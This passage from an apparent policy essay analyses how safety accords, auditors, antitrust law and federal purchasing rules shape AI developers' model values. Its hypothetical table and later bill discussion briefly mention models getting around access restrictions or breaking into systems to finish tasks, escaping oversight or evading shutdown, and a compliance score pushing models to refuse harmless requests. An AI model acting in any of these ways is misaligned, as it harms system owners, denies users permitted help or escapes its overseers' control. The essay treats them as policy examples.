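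None of the three undertakings settles how a model should treat a grieving user or an overconfident entrepreneur. They mainly cover procedures, such as audits, and to a lesser extent minimum limits, such as a ban on helping to make weapons. A purely procedural rule can let developers choose different values. For example, an auditor who checks whether each model follows its developer's own specification can pass both a blunt model and a gentle one. A minimum limit rules out some options, but only an agreement on values would determine how every developer chooses among the rest.

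### Five developers and ten questions

Suppose five developers, A to E, each answer ten yes-or-no questions about conduct. A shared safety rule requires all five to answer no to the first three.

| Will the model... | A | B | C | D | E | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| write attack code for a user who claims to own the target network? | Yes | No | No | No | No | All no |
| get around an access restriction to finish a task? | No | No | No | Yes | No | All no |
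| give an unverified researcher methods for growing a dangerous virus? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | All no |
| point out a plan's main flaw before praising it? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Unchanged |
| explain a ten-day fast to an adult? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unchanged |
| write in the voice of a user's dead father? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| write a resignation letter without asking about savings? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unchanged |
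| give an opinion on a contested political question? | Yes | No | No | No | No | Unchanged |
| recommend a competitor's product? | No | No | Yes | No | No | Unchanged |
| suggest that a heavy user take a break? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unchanged |

The rule lowers the average number of questions on which two randomly picked developers disagree from 5 out of ten to 3.6. The number of possible combinations of answers falls from 1,024 to 128, but five developers could only try five at a time, and their models still all differ from one another.

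The rule even makes it easier to compare B and D. They used to differ on both access restrictions and advice about fasting, but now they differ only on the advice, so if D's users come to more harm, that advice is a more likely cause.

How much developers could have learned without a shared safety rule depends on whether customers would have noticed a mistake. When a model breaks into someone else's system to finish a task, the victim is usually not a customer, so competition would have taught developers little about how the model should behave. Attack code is a harder case. People who defend networks need it to test their defenses, and if every model refuses to write it, nobody learns how much defensive work suffers. The developers could keep some of that evidence by allowing one of them to serve verified professionals and report the results.

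The side effects of compliance testing could reduce disagreement between developers more than the rule itself. Suppose auditors test compliance with a general score for refusing risky requests, and developers, to score well, also start to answer no to the questions about the fast, the dead father and the resignation letter. Average disagreement would then fall from 3.6 questions to 2, a bigger drop than the rule caused, and B and D would become identical, although nobody had agreed to standardize those three answers.

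### How a race makes developers alike

Coordination can also protect variety, because rivals in a hurry may all skip the same step. Suppose each of five developers earns 100 if they all spend three months testing a new model. A developer that skips the tests and releases early takes 5 from each rival, a gain of 20. But each developer that skips also costs all five 10, through accidents that frighten customers. Skipping leaves a developer 10 better off whatever the others do, so all five skip and each earns 50 instead of 100.

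In this example, all five developers make the same choice under competition, so a shared rule requiring the tests would not reduce variety. It would move all five to another choice worth twice as much. It would also give them three months to study slower questions, such as whether people later regretted a model's advice.

The example resembles a common view among people who want more cooperation. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) cites earlier work by Amanda Askell and others, who called the race on safety a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each developer believes it gains by defecting. Schnabel and Crane argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) that pressure to release models leaves less time for safeguards.

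The companies' statements also suggest that rivals' behavior affects their safety decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic said in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. On the day of the accord, according to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had called for faster testing of a model months before a serious security incident.

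The accord does little to change these incentives. It sets no minimum testing period and no penalty, so a company could have all four layers of control and still rush its testing. Not everyone agrees that competition is the problem. Europe's chief competition enforcer has said that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That is more plausible for leaked files, which drive away a developer's customers, than for a model that helps a stranger make a weapon.

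### Auditors, fixed costs and incumbents' methods

Few organisations can audit a frontier model, so the six signatories may end up hiring the same ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a private assessment industry would have to be built from scratch, and that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Whether the assessors are private or public, very few people would decide what counts as a safe model.

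Whether developers should share one auditor depends on whether it is worse to block a harmless approach or to allow a dangerous one. Suppose all five developers want to try the same unusual approach, and an auditor wrongly fails a harmless one 20 percent of the time. With one shared auditor, there is a 20 percent chance that nobody can try it. With five independent auditors, the chance that all of them fail it is 0.03 percent. Now suppose the approach is dangerous and an auditor wrongly passes it 10 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer is allowed to try it is 10 percent with a shared auditor and 41 percent with five independent ones. A single demanding auditor is therefore suitable for enforcing limits on catastrophic risks, but not for judging a chatbot's manner.

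Companies that choose their own auditors may pick lenient ones. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments require frontier developers to use external evaluators. To keep companies from picking an easy one, the proposal includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assignment removes evaluators' incentive to be lenient, but ratings would give them a reason to judge alike.

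Small developers would find the safety rules hardest to afford. An audit, a monitoring team and a board committee might together cost $10 million a year (a hypothetical but reasonable figure). Anthropic spent about that much on computing every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. The same amount would exceed the cost of renting chips to train the largest Apertus model, which was developed by Swiss universities. Those universities have not signed the accord and need not follow it. But if governments and large customers come to expect its four layers, developers without them will struggle to find buyers. This matters because public and community projects are among the developers most likely to try values that make no money.

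The accord also suits companies that run their own models. A developer can monitor a closed model during deployment because every request passes through its machines, but it cannot monitor an open-weight model running on somebody else's computer. Meta and Nvidia both release open models, so at least two signatories have reason to resist a strict reading of the accord, but smaller open-weight developers are not included in the meetings.

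Established companies have manipulated safety standards before. In 1980, the association that writes America's model electrical code considered allowing plastic conduit for wiring in more buildings. Steel producers, who made a competing conduit, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt the leading steel producer from liability under competition law. There were real arguments against the proposal, about toxic smoke from burning plastic. A safety rule can address a real danger and also protect incumbents, so the makers of the old product should not have the deciding vote.

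### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei wanted binding rules instead of the accord's promises. He had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI is advancing far faster than political institutions act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would require frontier laboratories to carry out risk assessments, undergo outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He did not call for a general pause.

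David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks had been much happier with the accord, saying that under it the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for any frontier laboratory, so they burden the richest least. A power to block training could hurt a newcomer whose unusual methods the regulator doesn't understand. The waiting period burdens the leaders instead, since only a leader has a much stronger model to delay. A wait of 60 to 90 days, if it applied only to the leaders, could let open models make up half to three-quarters of their four-month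 lag.

Hashim (2026) makes the opposite complaint about Anthropic in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, arguing that a draft bill the company circulated in October is weaker than a rival proposal in Congress and would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim concludes that business interests won. If so, that would be regulatory capture through rules that are too weak, which Sacks's objection does not cover.

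A company that sincerely feared its own technology and one that wanted to exclude rivals might propose the same law, so looking at motives can't settle the matter. The law's details are more revealing. A law that applied only above a high threshold of capability, and let developers meet its limits by any method that worked, would do little to help an incumbent keep others out. Amodei's plan is at least about dangerous capabilities, and it would leave all seven unsettled questions in the example above to the developers.

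### What competition law allows

American competition law treats an agreement between rivals differently from identical decisions they make independently. A developer can read a rival's specification and copy every line about users' feelings. If the two companies agree to use those lines, they may break section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. The law therefore offers some protection against developers agreeing to give their models the same values, but none against values becoming uniform through imitation or shared training data.

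Felstead explains that courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, and the court will not consider any justification. Agreements on product features usually come under the rule of reason because common standards, such as a plug that fits every socket, can help buyers.

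But safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided that competition is good, and an industry cannot defend a restraint by arguing otherwise. Five AI developers who agreed to ban flattery, arguing that competition encourages it, would have a similar problem. Felstead adds that a court might be more lenient if the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market.

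In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on quality, in a case that did not involve prices. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The three companies had agreed on matters such as the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. All three could clean exhaust better than the law required, but they had assured one another that they would not compete to do so. A group of AI developers could do the same with a safety standard by agreeing to do no more than it requires.

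Agreements to slow down carry the greatest legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. The scheme raises little legal concern if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, but a joint agreement looks like a limit on output. Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend than a joint agreement, though one company's failed test would still halt its rivals' work. The auditors in the White House accord assess only the company that hires them, so they should cause fewer legal problems.

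On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements rather than leaked documents. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, a colleague of Altman's confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are false. Eleven days after they filed, the leaders or parent companies of all four defendants had signed the accord.

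### An exemption for security risks

In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about listed security risks and agree to delay or limit a model to reduce them. The listed risks are theft by hostile states, help with weapons or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, models that escape oversight, and AI that improves itself in ways that make any of these more likely.

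Several conditions would keep the exemption narrow. Reducing the listed risks would have to be practically the only purpose of the agreement, and the companies would bear the burden of proving this in court. Before any joint delay, they would have to give the Department of Justice written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction if the agreement seemed likely to increase the risks overall.

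The bill's list of risks does not include ordinary model values. Two developers could probably use the bill to agree that their models must never evade a shutdown, since escaping oversight is a listed risk, but they could not use it to agree on political opinions or on how gently to criticise a business plan. That limit is about right for value discovery. The bill's weak point is secrecy, because the public would have no right to see the notices. If a joint restriction also changed how models treated ordinary users, researchers might see several models change at once and mistake this for independent judgment by each developer.

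Few people outside the industry want a wider antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the companies' request for protection to coordinate a slowdown "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that met the accord's signatories in December. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive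 standards in the name of safety.

The companies currently lack guidance on what cooperation the law allows. The FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complains. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in 2026. Meanwhile, doubt about the law may deter companies from cooperating even where cooperation is legal, which Lawfare calls dangerous in a field where competition already rewards cutting corners. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

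A statute would remove most of the legal difficulty, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. But it would not make developers' values more varied, because a value Congress imposed on every developer would be as uniform as one they agreed on in secret.

### Federal requirements on model values

The US government has gone further than the companies' accord in addressing values. *Winning the Race* (July 2025), the federal government's national plan for AI, recommended that agencies contract only with developers whose models are objective and free of ideological bias imposed from above. It also recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's standard guide to AI risks, which many companies use.

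Trump's executive order of the same month turned the purchasing recommendation into two requirements, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. A developer that breaks the terms may have to pay for the removal of its model.

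Neutrality is a choice about values, and people disagree about what it requires. But the order leaves developers a good deal of freedom. They can comply partly by disclosing their instructions and specifications, and the rules apply only to models that agencies buy. China's content rules, by contrast, cover every model offered to the Chinese public and require particular answers. A developer can also build a separate version for the government, as Anthropic has done for the military, though giving everyone the version that officials prefer may be cheaper.

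So far the order has not made the leading models politically alike. More than a year after it was issued, Grok and OpenAI's model still strongly favoured opposite parties in Convovo's election test, although both developers had federal contracts. Federal pressure may have contributed to the consumer chatbots' refusal to choose a candidate, but companies with customers in both parties already have sufficient reason to refuse.

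Purchasing rules are mild compared with the pressure the government put on Anthropic. When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Department of Defense use Claude for all lawful purposes, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Companies that work for the military then had a reason to avoid Claude too. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures.

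Anthropic kept its two limits, so separate ownership preserved a difference that the government wanted to remove. But the consequences for Anthropic were serious enough to make other developers hesitate to do the same. All five developers can be independent of rivals, investors and shared suppliers and still fear the same customer. That fear would most affect values that few users would pay extra for, such as a refusal to help with surveillance, because a developer that gave them up would lose little business elsewhere.

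Much of the contact between officials and developers is also private. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the government was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models in July 2026. The next month, Tucker (2026) described in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI. Many of its details were confidential. If a developer makes its model more cautious after a private meeting, rivals may assume that users wanted the change, and copy it.
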